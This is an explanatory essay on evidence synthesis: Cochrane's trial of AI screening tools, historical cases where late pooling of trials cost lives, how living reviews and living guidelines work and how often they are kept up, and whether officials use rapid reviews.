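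Cochrane is now running a trial that could settle part of the dispute. Under the protocol, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, teams updating about 15 Cochrane reviews will compare AI tools with the usual human process for title and abstract screening, full-text screening, and data extraction. The design comes from the platform trials that tested COVID-19 treatments, in which several treatments share one control group. Researchers can drop a tool that performs badly at an interim analysis and add a new one without starting again, which is useful when the technology changes faster than a normal study can finish.

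Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. Its relations with companies can be awkward. One of its journals had invited the developers of Nested Knowledge to write about their system and published the paper in October 2025, then retracted it over conflicts of interest that the developers had disclosed, Retraction Watch reported.

The trial will measure accuracy, time on task, ease of use and whether a tool gives the same answer twice. It will also trace how errors affect a review's conclusions. Gerald Gartlehner, who leads the trial, told Cochrane that no study had yet quantified this effect. Reviewers do not agree on how accurate a tool has to be, so his team used a survey and expert advice to help set its thresholds. In its September 2026 methods report, Cochrane still expected the first findings later that year.

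### Hours saved and weeks saved

Automation can shorten the wait for a finished review by more or less than the working time it saves. Suppose two volunteers need 90 hours to screen the records for a review, and fit the work into their evenings over ten weeks. A tool that screens the records overnight saves 90 hours of work and shortens the wait by about ten weeks. If the volunteers must then check the output and can't start for a month, about a month of that ten-week saving is lost, even if the checking takes only an afternoon.

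AI could plausibly save up to about ten months on the reviews of animal studies, which took 11.5 months to reach submission and nearly five more to reach publication. If AI made everything before submission ten times as fast, the total would fall from 16.2 months to about 6, and an official who got the review directly from its authors could have it in five weeks. No result from Norway or from Cochrane's own tests comes close to that speedup, which would require both faster software and faster decisions by people.

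Organisations can also shorten the wait without AI. The Norwegian institute's hurried reviews of 2020 took one to three days, while its ordinary commissions in the following years took about 28 weeks. AI might let a team work at roughly the 2020 speed with fewer omissions. To find out, researchers would have to record when the client received each review, as Rose and colleagues did, but with current tools and many more reviews. CESAR measures time on task, so its results would not show how much sooner clients receive their reviews.

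## Cases where late synthesis cost lives

In a few medical cases where patients were harmed, researchers later worked out how soon someone could have found the right answer by combining the existing studies. They mostly used cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials in the order they appeared and recalculates the pooled estimate after each one.

In the invented example below, 200 patients in each trial get a drug and 200 do not. The odds of death are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive. The odds ratio is the odds with the drug divided by the odds without it, so a ratio below 1 favours the drug.

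| Trial | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it | Pooled odds ratio so far | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 30 | 0.77 | 0.43 to 1.38 |
| Second | 20 | 31 | 0.69 | 0.45 to 1.04 |
| Third | 27 | 29 | 0.76 | 0.54 to 1.06 |
| Fourth | 21 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.97 |

None of the four trials is statistically significant alone, so a doctor who read them one at a time might conclude that the drug doesn't work. The pooled result becomes significant after the fourth trial, when the confidence interval no longer includes 1.

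Every recalculation is also another chance of a false positive. If a drug does nothing, and researchers test the pooled results at the usual 5 per cent significance level after each of five equally sized trials, they will get a significant result at some point about 14 per cent of the time.

### Streptokinase and the textbooks

Streptokinase dissolves the blood clots that cause most heart attacks. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) pooled 33 trials of the drug from 1959 to 1988. The reduction in deaths became statistically significant in 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, with an odds ratio of 0.74 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92). Researchers then enrolled 34,542 patients in 25 more trials, which narrowed the interval but hardly changed the estimate. Two trials, GISSI in Italy (almost 12,000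 patients) and the international ISIS-2 (17,187), account for more than four-fifths of those later patients.

In the ISIS-2 trial, 1,029 of the 8,595 patients on a placebo infusion died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 791 of the 8,592 on streptokinase, a difference of 238 deaths (*Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither*, 1988).

Far more patients missed the drug outside the trials. *Impact of clinical trials on clinical practice* (Ketley and Woods, 1993) studied an English region of 4.7 million people with more than 10,000 heart attack admissions a year. By 1991–92, 35 to 50 per cent of these patients were getting a clot-dissolving drug. If the drug saved 28 lives per 1,000 patients treated, as in ISIS-2, this level of use would save roughly 100 to 140 lives a year in the region. England has about ten times as many people, so each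 year of delay may have led to 1,000 or more avoidable deaths nationwide.

Lau's group also compared what pooled trials could have shown with what experts recommended in 30 years of review articles and textbook chapters on heart attacks (Antman, Lau and colleagues, 1992, *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials and recommendations*). The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* quotes the main results. After pooling could have shown that clot-dissolving drugs worked, it took 13 years for more than half of the experts to recommend them, even for particular groups of patients. Some experts also kept recommending drugs that pooled trials would have shown to be dangerous.

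For aspirin and similar drugs the delay was ten years, and a meta-analysis came out after the first four. Faster synthesis could therefore have removed at most four of the ten years. For the other six, most experts still didn't recommend the drugs for routine use, even though the pooled result was in print.

Reviewing eight streptokinase trials by hand would have taken perhaps a year. Most of the 13-year delay occurred because nobody had started a review, since researchers rarely pooled trials in 1973. Automation could help most in a case like this by making pooling routine.

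### Babies sleeping on their fronts

The largest estimate of harm concerns advice to parents about babies' sleeping position. Babies who sleep on their fronts are at much higher risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the sudden, unexplained death of a baby. Benjamin Spock's best-selling *Baby and Child Care* recommended in 1955 that babies sleep on their backs, but the 1956 edition recommended the front. Spock later argued that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit. Many other writers repeated this argument, and some books still recommended the front position in 1988.

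*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) compared the advice in 83 books and pamphlets with 40 studies of sleeping position. Nearly all the studies compared babies who had died with living babies from the same community. Gilbert and colleagues pooled the studies in order of publication and found that those published by 1970 showed a significantly higher risk of sudden infant death for babies on their fronts than for babies on their backs (odds ratio 2.93, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47).

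The first published overview appeared in 1988, and the British government began its "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991. SIDS then fell by 50 to 70 per cent in many countries that ran such campaigns. To estimate the harm of the old advice, Gilbert and colleagues assumed that England and Wales could have had the rate seen in the year after the British campaign, 0.6 deaths per 1,000 live births, from 1974. On that assumption, better advice would have prevented 11,000 deaths there by 1991, or about 600 a year. They estimated at least 50,000 such deaths in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia.

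The evidence in 1970 was thinner than the pooled figure suggests. It came from two studies with 246 deaths between them, and fewer than 40 of those babies had slept on their fronts. The lead researcher on one study doubted his own result. The other study, published in 1965, reported that babies who died were less likely to have been on their backs, according to Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026). But its results for all three positions came out only in 1972, as a chart, and Gilbert's team had to get the numbers from the author. A reviewer in 1970 therefore could not have done this calculation from published papers.

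A review in 1972 might still have prevented most of the deaths. If a campaign had followed three years later, as one did after the 1988 overview, the advice would have changed in 1975. A cautious reviewer might only have asked for more studies, but even that could have helped a great deal. Several teams collected data on sleeping position in the 1970s and early 1980s, yet nobody published a study on it between 1970 and 1986.

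Acting on weak evidence was also reasonable because turning a baby over is free and easy to reverse. Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence that babies on their backs inhale vomit more often. They found that babies on their fronts sleep longer and have rounder heads, but those benefits are small compared with a possible tripling of the risk of death. Nobody could ethically have run a randomised trial, so waiting for one made no sense. The case for speed is very strong when advice may be killing people and is free to change.

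### Aprotinin trials that continued after the answer was clear

Surgeons used aprotinin to reduce bleeding during heart operations. Fergusson and colleagues (2005) ran a cumulative meta-analysis of 64 randomised trials published between 1987 and 2002. By the 12th trial, in 1992, it was clear that the drug greatly reduced the need for blood transfusions, but researchers went on to publish another 52 trials.

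Later researchers mostly ignored the earlier trials. Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin* reports that the share of relevant earlier trials that each new paper cited fell from a high of 33 per cent to 10 per cent. Only 7 of 44 later papers cited the largest trial. Systematic reviews came out in 1994 and 1997, but none of the trial reports cited either.

The harm in this case was mainly avoidable transfusions in the control groups and wasted research money. Faster reviews would have prevented little of it, because trials continued for years after two reviews were available. Funders and ethics committees could have stopped many of the trials by requiring researchers to check the existing evidence first. With AI, such a check takes little effort, but funders or ethics committees still have to require it.

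Those 64 trials also left open the more important question of how aprotinin compared with its cheaper alternatives. CTV News' *Anti-bleeding drug linked to higher death rate* reports that nobody had compared them directly until BART, a Canadian trial that Fergusson helped lead. Aprotinin cost $1,200 to $1,500 per patient, compared with about $150 for tranexamic acid. BART stopped early, after 2,331 of a planned 3,000 patients, when about 6 per cent of those on aprotinin had died within 30 days, compared with about 4 per cent on each of two other drugs.

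The manufacturer withdrew aprotinin, but the dispute continued. *Putting the record straight on aprotinin as safe and effective* (2013) pooled the trials again, including BART, and defended the drug. A very fast synthesis in 1992 would have correctly shown surgeons that aprotinin reduced transfusions. More of them might then have used it before anyone knew how its death rate compared with the alternatives.

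### Whether doctors would have acted on the pooled trials

Claims that late synthesis cost lives assume that doctors would have followed an earlier synthesis. There is some evidence on this for streptokinase, because pooled results appeared before the large trials. *Effect of intravenous streptokinase on acute myocardial infarction* (Stampfer, Goldhaber and colleagues, 1982), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, pooled earlier results and estimated that the drug reduced deaths by about a fifth. A second overview followed in 1985, and GISSI confirmed the benefit early in 1986.

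Early in 1987, 2 per cent of British consultants who answered a survey said they routinely gave clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Two years later, after ISIS-2, the figure was 68 per cent. Routine use of aspirin and similar drugs, which ISIS-2 also tested, rose from 9 to 84 per cent over the same period.

In *Influences upon the diffusion of thrombolysis for acute myocardial infarction in England*, Cook, Packer and colleagues (2004) asked English cardiologists years later what had changed practice. The cardiologists gave a similar account and saw GISSI and ISIS-2 as the main influence on early adoption. This is weaker evidence than the surveys because some of them answered with a timeline of historical events in front of them.

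Actual use of the drug grew more slowly than the surveys suggest. Ketley and Woods found that use rose for several years after the large trials and varied almost sixfold between districts in 1989–90. It was highest in the districts that had participated most in the trials. Perhaps hospitals that already favoured the drug were more likely to join. But if taking part taught doctors to use it, some of the trials that look redundant in a cumulative meta-analysis also helped spread the treatment.

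There is also a good argument that doctors in 1973 would have been right to hesitate. Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, note that some of the early trials compared streptokinase with a placebo, some with no treatment, and others with heparin, which is itself an anti-clotting drug. The trials also counted deaths over different periods, from three weeks to six months, and some had doubtful randomisation. Boesen and Gluud think the trials were too different to pool validly.

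Boesen and Gluud pooled the trials anyway, using a stricter threshold that allows for repeated testing and for disagreement between trials. By that threshold, the evidence became conclusive only in 1985, 12 years later than in Lau's analysis and after both GISSI and ISIS-2 had begun. Boesen and Gluud work at the unit that developed this method, and they did not register a protocol beforehand. But even their later date came before most British doctors used the drug.

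An early synthesis would more realistically have led to an earlier large trial. The ISIS-2 group wrote that it and the GISSI team had set out to test the result of an overview. ISIS-2 recruited all its patients in less than three years. If someone had pooled the eight trials in 1973 and started a trial the size of ISIS-2 soon after, doctors could have had a convincing answer by the late 1970s, about ten years sooner.

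But that would have taken more than a quick review. According to the James Lind Library's *Reflections on the design and analysis of clinical trials and meta-analyses*, it became clear only by the late 1980s how many patients a reliable trial needs.

### Magnesium, where the early answer was wrong

Pooling small trials gave the right answer about streptokinase but the wrong one about magnesium. Eight small trials of magnesium infusions after a heart attack, with about 1,000 patients in total, together suggested that the treatment halved deaths. LIMIT-2, a trial of more than 2,000 patients in Leicester, then found a reduction of about a quarter, which was just statistically significant. Magnesium was also cheap and simple to give.

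*ISIS-4*, the report of a much larger trial by the international collaboration that ran ISIS-2, found no benefit from magnesium. The trial enrolled 58,050 patients at 1,086 hospitals between 1991 and 1993. Within five weeks, 7.64 per cent of those given magnesium had died, compared with 7.24 per cent of those not given it. The difference could be due to chance, but a worthwhile benefit is very unlikely. Magnesium also caused 12 more cases of heart failure per 1,000 patients and 5 more of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood.

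Supporters of magnesium objected that many patients in ISIS-4 had received it too late, or only after a clot-dissolving drug had started to work. But deaths were slightly higher with magnesium even among the 23,000 patients who entered the trial within six hours of their first symptoms, and the same was true whether or not patients had received a clot-dissolving drug.

Small trials can mislead in this way even when their pooled result is highly significant. With so few deaths, only a very large effect can reach significance, and few heart treatments have one. A pooled estimate that a treatment halves deaths is therefore more likely to reflect chance or selective publication than the treatment's real effect. The ISIS-4 group noted that people had suspected the early magnesium estimate was exaggerated. An overview of small trials also suggested that nitrates, another heart treatment, might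 cut early deaths by as much as a third, but ISIS-4 found no clear reduction.

The evidence for magnesium after LIMIT-2 looked quite similar to the evidence for streptokinase in 1973. In each case, trial results from 2,000 to 3,000 patients suggested about a quarter fewer deaths, although the streptokinase result was statistically stronger. A few thousand patients are usually too few to establish whether a drug with real side effects has a moderate benefit, but faster synthesis can still identify which treatments deserve a large trial. ISIS-4 took only about two years to enrol its patients, much less than the 11 years between 1973, when pooled trials first favoured streptokinase, and the start of GISSI.

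## Living reviews and whether updates reach decisions

Researchers could have pooled the streptokinase trials in 1973, but no team had the job of checking whether the evidence had changed. A living review gives a team that job. Elliott, Turner and colleagues (2014) proposed the method in *Living Systematic Reviews* because reviews lagged far behind the research. For studies of brain and spinal injuries, for example, the median time from publication to inclusion in a systematic review ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 years.

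### How a living review works

The team keeps one search running and usually gets a new batch of results every month. Reviewers screen each batch, extract data from eligible studies and add it to the meta-analysis. The team keeps revising a single online document instead of publishing a new paper every few years.

The team also needs a rule for when a new study triggers an update. Some teams update at fixed intervals, and others wait for evidence that could change the conclusions. *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis*, the protocol for a living review of a type of psychosis drug, combines the two. The team checks the search results every three months but updates the review only if the new evidence is likely to substantially change the results, such as the direction or size of an effect. This saves work, but readers can't tell whether an unchanged review is still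 being monitored unless the team tells them.

Elliott and colleagues suggested a similar rule for journals. If the search finds no new studies, the team only updates the search date. If new studies barely change the estimate, an editor checks the revision. Only a substantial change goes to referees, who have to work quickly.

Frequent updating makes the problem of repeated testing worse. For a drug that does nothing, the chance of a false positive grows from 14 per cent over five trials to about 25 per cent over 20. Searching more often does not by itself raise this risk, because there is no need for a new test in a month without new data.

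Sequential methods limit the risk of a false positive from repeated testing by requiring stronger evidence at each test. With five tests, a significance level of about 1.6 per cent for each keeps the overall risk at 5 per cent. Elliott and colleagues call these methods controversial in meta-analysis, partly because an estimate publicised for crossing a threshold may be biased.

Bayesian methods instead combine the trials with a prior, which describes how plausible different effects were beforehand. Suppose the prior gives a 95 per cent chance that the odds ratio is between 0.5 and 2, and a small first trial finds 0.5, with a confidence interval of 0.25 to 1. The prior and the trial carry equal weight, so the combined estimate is 0.71, with an interval of 0.43 to 1.15. A prior like this would have made the early magnesium trials look less impressive.

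A living review can feed a living guideline, in which a panel revises individual recommendations as the evidence changes, without waiting to redo the whole document. Both require ongoing work. Elliott and colleagues recommended living reviews in 2014 and again in 2017, mainly for questions that matter to decisions, where the evidence is uncertain and new studies are on the way.

### How often an update changes the answer

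The usual figures on how fast reviews go out of date come from a 2007 study by Shojania and colleagues. Elliott and colleagues cite its estimate that within two years of publication, 23 per cent of reviews are missing new evidence that would substantially change their conclusions about a treatment. According to *PROTOCOL*, a plan for a study of publication times at Campbell, 7 per cent showed signs of this on the day they came out. Reviews age faster in busy fields, where half are out of date in just under three years, according to *Systematic online living evidence summaries*.

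Updates change a review's own conclusions much less often. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, a study of Cochrane's reviews on pregnancy and childbirth, cites earlier findings that only 3 to 9 per cent of Cochrane updates changed the results and conclusions. At the time, Cochrane's policy was to update reviews every two years.

COVID-19 was very different. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 recommendations from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England. NICE updated or withdrew its drug recommendations at a rate of about 0.7 per recommendation per year.

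The table uses these rates to estimate how many days a year a review or recommendation would be out of date. The estimates assume that changes come at a constant rate and that the team publishes as soon as it has searched.

| Basis for the rate | Changes a year per 100 | Days out of date with yearly updates | Days out of date with monthly updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane updates that changed conclusions, one every two years | 1.5 to 4.5 | 3 to 8 | Less than 1 |
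| Shojania's estimate for reviews in general | 13 | 23 | 2 |
| Reviews in busy fields | 23 | 39 | 3 |
| NICE's COVID-19 drug recommendations | 71 | 103 | 11 |

By Shojania's estimate, monthly updating keeps an ordinary review current for three more weeks a year. For 100 such reviews, teams would run 1,100 more searches a year and learn of about 13 changes five or six months sooner, or about 85 extra searches per change. That is a poor use of people's time, but it may be a good use of software that costs almost nothing to run. For the COVID-19 drugs, the gain was about three months a year, although the NICE figure includes some minor edits, so it overstates how often the evidence changed.

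The delay between search and publication can matter more than the interval between searches. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* found a median of eight months between the last search and publication. With yearly searches, a new study would then wait an average of six months for the next search and eight more for publication, or 14 in total. Searching monthly would cut the total to 8.5 months, while searching yearly but publishing within a month would cut it to seven.

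Experts who maintain Australia's living stroke guidelines seem to agree that monthly searches are too frequent. Turner, McDonald and colleagues (2022) asked them about 44 of the guidelines' topics in *How frequently should “living” guidelines be updated?* and received 57 assessments. Most recommended keeping the topic living, but only three recommended monthly searches, while 17 recommended yearly ones. Since 2017 the team had added new studies to 40 of the 44 topics, changed recommendations in eight, and begun revising them in six more.

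An update that doesn't change a review's conclusion still has some value, because officials are more likely to believe the conclusion if they know that someone searched for new evidence last month.

### How long teams keep updating

All of this assumes that the updates happen. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, checked the 25 living reviews that Cochrane published on COVID-19. By June 2023, 13 had no updates, eight had one and only four had more than one. Six reviews were meant to be updated every four to six months, and one kept to that schedule. De Silva and colleagues also cite two wider surveys that found lower update rates, about a quarter of 64 living reviews on COVID-19 and 38 per cent of 213 living reviews on all subjects.

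De Silva and colleagues were able to compare 16 of the Cochrane reviews with a complete list of relevant trials. The reviews left out 119 of the 241 trials, and the missing trials had more than 36,000 participants in total. Most of the missing trials came out after the latest version of the review. Another 49 came out between the review's submission to Cochrane and its publication, when no search tool could have added them.

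Cochrane became much slower to publish reviews during the pandemic. Of the 19 versions that authors submitted before October 2021, 18 came out within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later did. One author said of a review that "by the time it gets published, it's out of date again".

The six authors who gave interviews had several reasons for stopping or slowing down. Their normal work resumed, funding ended, and screening took too long. Weak studies also kept adding work without improving the answer, and one team retired its review for that reason. Most knew their searches were old but believed their conclusions still held.

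They may have been right, but readers usually had no way to check. Only one of the 20 reviews still labelled as living gave access to evidence found after publication, through a public spreadsheet. There is also some reason for doubt, because six of the 12 updated reviews reported changed conclusions in their latest version. The share would probably be lower for the others, since some teams updated only when they expected a change. De Silva and colleagues call reviews that are living in name only "zombie" reviews. Two of the three researchers helped write Cochrane's guidance on living reviews and all three support the method, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failures.

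It is often right to stop updating a living review. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* recommends that the protocol state when the team will stop, for example once the estimates are stable or the question no longer matters. The *BMJ* reconsiders each living review after two years. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes a Cochrane review that has kept going, with monthly searches and three full updates in two years.

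### From a new trial to a new recommendation

Australia's COVID-19 guidelines show how fast a well-staffed team can work. *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance* (McDonald and Turner, 2024) describes how an information specialist checked journals, preprints and alerts every morning and posted new trials to the team, which met at 9.30 to divide up the work. Panels of clinicians met weekly to revise recommendations, and a study found one day late could miss that week's edition. A British trial's hydroxychloroquine results came out on 15 July 2020, and the next day's edition drew attention to them.

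*Weekly updating of guideline recommendations was feasible* found that, over the first year, drug studies took a median of 27 days to get from publication into the guidelines, or 22 days for studies with 100 or more participants. Ordinary guidelines take far longer. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* found that German cancer guidelines took an average of 1.7 years to turn a published phase III trial (the large kind that usually precedes approval) into a recommendation. The two measures differ slightly, because a study can be added to a guideline without changing the guideline's recommendations.

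This speed took a lot of people. Turner, Elliott and colleagues (2022) report in *The Australian living guidelines for the clinical care of people with COVID-19* that after five months the project had 11 full-time staff, seven panels and more than 200 contributors. The staff had screened about 4,100 records, fewer than 200 a week, and the panels had met 89 times. In June 2020, people on the project said "The limit is not tech, it's humans". By late August, though, staff were also frustrated by the tasks they still had to do by hand. The team stopped updating the guidelines in 2023.

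NICE took 29 days on average from deciding that a recommendation needed an update to publishing or withdrawing it. That average leaves out any time before staff noticed a new trial. More importantly, 1,074 of the 1,182 recommendations rested on the committee's consensus and cited no studies, so faster synthesis could have done little for them until someone ran the research.

The World Health Organization (WHO) also kept a living guideline on COVID-19 drugs. McMaster Health Forum's *Living guidelines* gives four weeks from evidence to publication as the target for such projects, and lists peer review among the causes of delay. *Exploring the Impact of Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating COVID-19 Therapeutics* found that WHO's guideline used only 63 of 332 eligible trials as evidence. Researchers had registered but not published 157 of the 332, and updating a guideline more often cannot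 make up for unreleased results.

National authorities did not always follow WHO's advice either. *Comparison of WHO versus national COVID-19 therapeutic guidelines across the world* (Cokljat, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) compared WHO's COVID-19 treatment advice with member states' guidelines and found "not exactly a perfect match".

None of these studies measured whether patients got different treatment because a guideline was living. The Australian and NICE figures cover only the time until a guideline changed. The closest evidence on practice is self-reported. *Awareness, value and use of the Australian living guidelines*, by Millard, Elliott and colleagues, surveyed 287 Australian health workers, and more than half said they had used the COVID-19 guidelines in their own clinical decisions. They might have made many of the same decisions with an ordinary guideline.

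*Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?* (Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues, 2024) asked users of the stroke guidelines to compare the living version with the old one. About two-thirds said they trusted the living version more and were more likely to follow it. But only 178 of the 18,240 people on the mailing list answered any part of the survey, and they were probably the keenest users.

Wiles and colleagues also found that the number of people visiting the online stroke guidelines more than tripled between 2016 and 2020. Much of the increase in page views came right after a new edition in September 2017, before the government-funded pilot of living updates began in 2018. They recommend that future evaluations include measures of clinical practice. One way to do this would be to compare hospital prescribing records before and after a recommendation changed, ideally alongside records from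 a country whose guideline changed later.

### Which steps the AI tools cover

AI tools for living reviews mostly help with the early steps. *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) found 24 studies that used 34 AI or partly automated tools. Eighteen tools helped with searching and screening, 20 with extracting data or judging bias, and 10 with analysis, with some tools counted more than once. Only one, RobotReviewer LIVE, helped publish the update.

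Three of the 24 studies measured whether the tools saved effort, all in searching and screening. One reported 46 per cent less screening time per abstract, and another estimated savings of 2 to 13 hours. These savings matter for living reviews because the screening workload was one reason Cochrane's teams gave them up. But the studies did not measure how much sooner an updated review reached its readers.

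The count suggests that tool builders have neglected publication, but it is a rough guide. Publishing may need fewer specialised tools than screening, and authors can now ask any general-purpose language model to redraft a results section. GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the models Song and colleagues name, are already old.

Their paper is itself a living review and shows the same delay. The team searched up to 2 April 2025 and planned monthly updates for a year, but the first version was published on 27 January 2026, when nearly ten of those twelve months had passed.

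Journals can shorten their part of that delay without AI. During the pandemic, *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a short alert when new studies did not change a review's conclusions, and a full update only when they did.

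## Whether policymakers use rapid reviews

Officials often say they would use more evidence if it arrived in time. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covered 145 studies of what helps or hinders policymakers in using research. Of the 105 studies that reported a barrier, poor access to research appeared in 63, unclear, irrelevant or unreliable findings in 54, and timing or opportunity in 42. No other barrier appeared in more than 26.

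An earlier review, by Innvær and colleagues in 2002, had similar findings. It covered 24 studies, mostly interviews and small surveys with health policymakers. Late or irrelevant research was one of the main barriers to using research, along with a lack of personal contact with researchers, mutual mistrust, and struggles over power and budgets. Policymakers also said it helped if research confirmed current policy, but getting that kind of research to them sooner would rarely change a decision.

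These studies are weak evidence that lateness keeps research out of decisions. Oliver and colleagues counted how many studies mentioned each barrier, which does not show how much each one matters. Most of the studies reported what people believed or remembered. Only 14 offered documentary proof of how officials used evidence, and only 11 reported direct observations. Many of the people interviewed were researchers, who may find it easier to think that their work came too late than that nobody wanted it. Officials may also find it easier to say that a study arrived late than to say that the minister disliked it.

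The timing category also combines two problems, research that arrives after the decision and officials who have no time to read research that already exists. Faster reviews solve only the first, though short summaries, which AI can also write, may help with the second. Kellner's *Do research findings need to be timely to influence policy making?* cites a survey of more than 2,000 Australian officials in which over half said they lacked time to read the academic literature on key topics in their work. It also cites a 2024 review of 21 studies of legislatures. Eight of those studies identified lack of time and the need for quick decisions as an obstacle, but only two identified untimely research.

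The studies also reported much the same obstacles everywhere, although prisons and hospitals, or rich and poor countries, should face different ones. Oliver and colleagues suspect this is because the studies used similar methods. In *New directions in evidence-based policy research* (2014), Oliver, Lorenc and Innvær (who had led the 2002 review) ask whether the barriers are real at all or come from the way researchers study them.

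To show that lateness reduces use, researchers would have to compare how often officials use late and timely research on similar questions. Kellner describes a 2024 computer simulation by Lammers and colleagues that made a similar comparison. In the simulation, evidence had to come early to have an effect, and greater certainty could not make up for lateness. But the simulated policymakers influence one another's opinions over time, so the result may partly reflect how quickly the model lets them settle on a view.

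### What happened to reviews that officials ordered

Studies of rapid reviews that officials commissioned report very high rates of use. The table shows six of these studies. The last four rows concern rapid health technology assessments, which advise a health service on whether to pay for a drug, device or procedure. The results in those rows come from Tricco, Antony and colleagues (2015), *A scoping review of rapid review methods*.

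| Reviews | Number | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Australian health agencies, 2006–15 | 139 | Agencies used 134 |
| US Veterans Health Administration, 2011–15 | 11 | Five created or supported a directive |
| Study from 2000 | 20 | 14 influenced a policy decision |
| Hospital service, 2005 | 16 | The hospital put all 16 into effect |
| Survey from 2009 | 15 | All influenced a decision, about half of them through their conclusions |
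| Study from 2012 | 58 | All informed decisions to start or stop paying for something |

The Australian figures come from Moore and colleagues, who studied a service called Evidence Check at the Sax Institute in Sydney. Agencies used 96 per cent of the reviews that the study followed up, and planned to use four of the other five. Of the 338 uses they reported, 76 were to settle the details of a policy or programme, 47 were to negotiate with each other, and 35 were to identify or compare alternative solutions. The last kind is probably the most likely to change which option an agency chooses, but it made up only a tenth of the total. It accounted for 27 per cent of uses by central government agencies and 6 per cent of uses by frontline ones.

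The total depends on a generous definition of use, which included thinking about a review's findings or telling others about them. Almost any agency that had paid for a review would have used it in this sense. Moore also works for the institute that runs the service. Moore and colleagues searched online for traces of use and found 82 more, but 42 of these were on websites or in online and social media, and only seven were in new or revised policy or programme documents. The Ugandan service applied a stricter test by asking officials whether the course of action had changed, and they said yes for fewer than half of their requests.

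The Veterans Health Administration runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans. In *User survey finds rapid evidence reviews increased uptake of evidence*, Peterson, Floyd and colleagues (2016) surveyed the 35 leaders who had requested its first 12 rapid reviews, and 16 replied. Fifteen of them said what they would have done without the review. About six would have relied on expert opinion, four would have used another source of evidence, and three would have had to decide without any evidence review.

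These answers are the best sign in any of the studies that rapid reviews bring evidence into decisions that would otherwise have gone without it, but they don't show that the reviews changed those decisions. All 16 leaders agreed with the findings of their review, perhaps because it persuaded them or because it confirmed what they already thought. At least one review challenged existing policy by finding no evidence for a rule that patients with a positive bowel cancer screening test must have a colonoscopy within 60 days. All 16 also said that other factors influenced their decision, most often expert opinion, other offices and other interested groups.

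The programme also reserved rapid reviews for questions that senior managers ranked as a top priority, where delay could do harm, and where the organisation already had a way to act on the findings quickly. The chance that the organisation would act on a review was therefore already high when the reviewers started.

None of these studies shows how much speed contributed to officials' use of the reviews. In the Australian and US programmes, officials chose the question, helped to define its scope, and later reported whether they had used the answer. Nobody compared these rapid reviews with slower ones that officials had commissioned in the same way. Australian officials spent several hours on each request and their agencies paid for the review, so they might also have used a review that took a year if the decision could wait. One agency said its review was late but used it anyway.

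The same studies could also understate the value of speed. The US reviews took a median of 14.5 weeks, and the Australian ones typically took 12 to 16 weeks. Only officials who could wait that long would have ordered one, so the figures leave out anyone with a five-day deadline. If AI let these services answer in a week, they could take on questions nobody sends them now.

### The missing test

Haby, Chapman and colleagues (2016), in *Designing a rapid response program to support evidence-informed decision-making in the Americas*, looked for evidence that rapid reviews increase the use of research. They found 40 systematic reviews of ways to promote evidence-informed decisions, but none of these had found a study that tested how to get officials to use rapid reviews. They concluded that there was no support for the idea that rapid reviews alone increase uptake, but this reflects a lack of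 tests, not tests that found no effect.

They also examined four rapid review services, including the Ugandan and Australian ones, and none had formally evaluated its effect on the use of evidence. Other methods, including tailored messages, printed educational materials and the support of respected local colleagues, had measurable effects. But most of that research was on health professionals, who make the same kinds of decisions repeatedly, so it may not apply to a ministry making a single choice.

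There still seems to be no trial that compares decisions made with and without a rapid review, or with a fast review and a slow one. A 2011 protocol, *Effects of an evidence service on health-system policy makers' use of research evidence*, described a randomised trial of easier access to existing systematic reviews. Even a clear result from that trial would not show what producing new reviews faster would achieve.

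A trial of whether faster answers change decisions would be quite practical for a service that receives more requests than it can answer at once. The service could randomly choose which requests to answer first, ask each official beforehand what they intend to do, and later check official records to see what they did.

### Thailand's iodine tablets

A case from Thailand shows that a rapid review can strongly influence one part of a decision and barely affect another. *Lessons drawn from research utilization in the maternal iodine supplementation policy development* (Tonmukayakul, Pérez Velasco and colleagues, 2012) describes how the government came to give iodine to pregnant women. Too little iodine in pregnancy can harm a child's intelligence. In 2009, an outside assessment found that the country's programme of adding iodine to salt was not working and that 60 to 70 per cent of pregnant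 women had less iodine than they should.

In November 2009, a national committee on early childhood asked the health ministry to provide supplements. Most of the groups involved agreed in principle, and in March 2010 the ministry announced tablets of iodine, iron and folic acid. But public health schemes could not pay for the tablets, which were not on the national list of essential medicines. In April, the committee in charge of the list chose capsules of iodised oil instead, partly because it worried that products with many nutrients would give women too much vitamin A. The oil came off the list in September, after health professionals warned that it could cause an overactive thyroid in a country where iodine deficiency was only mild to moderate.

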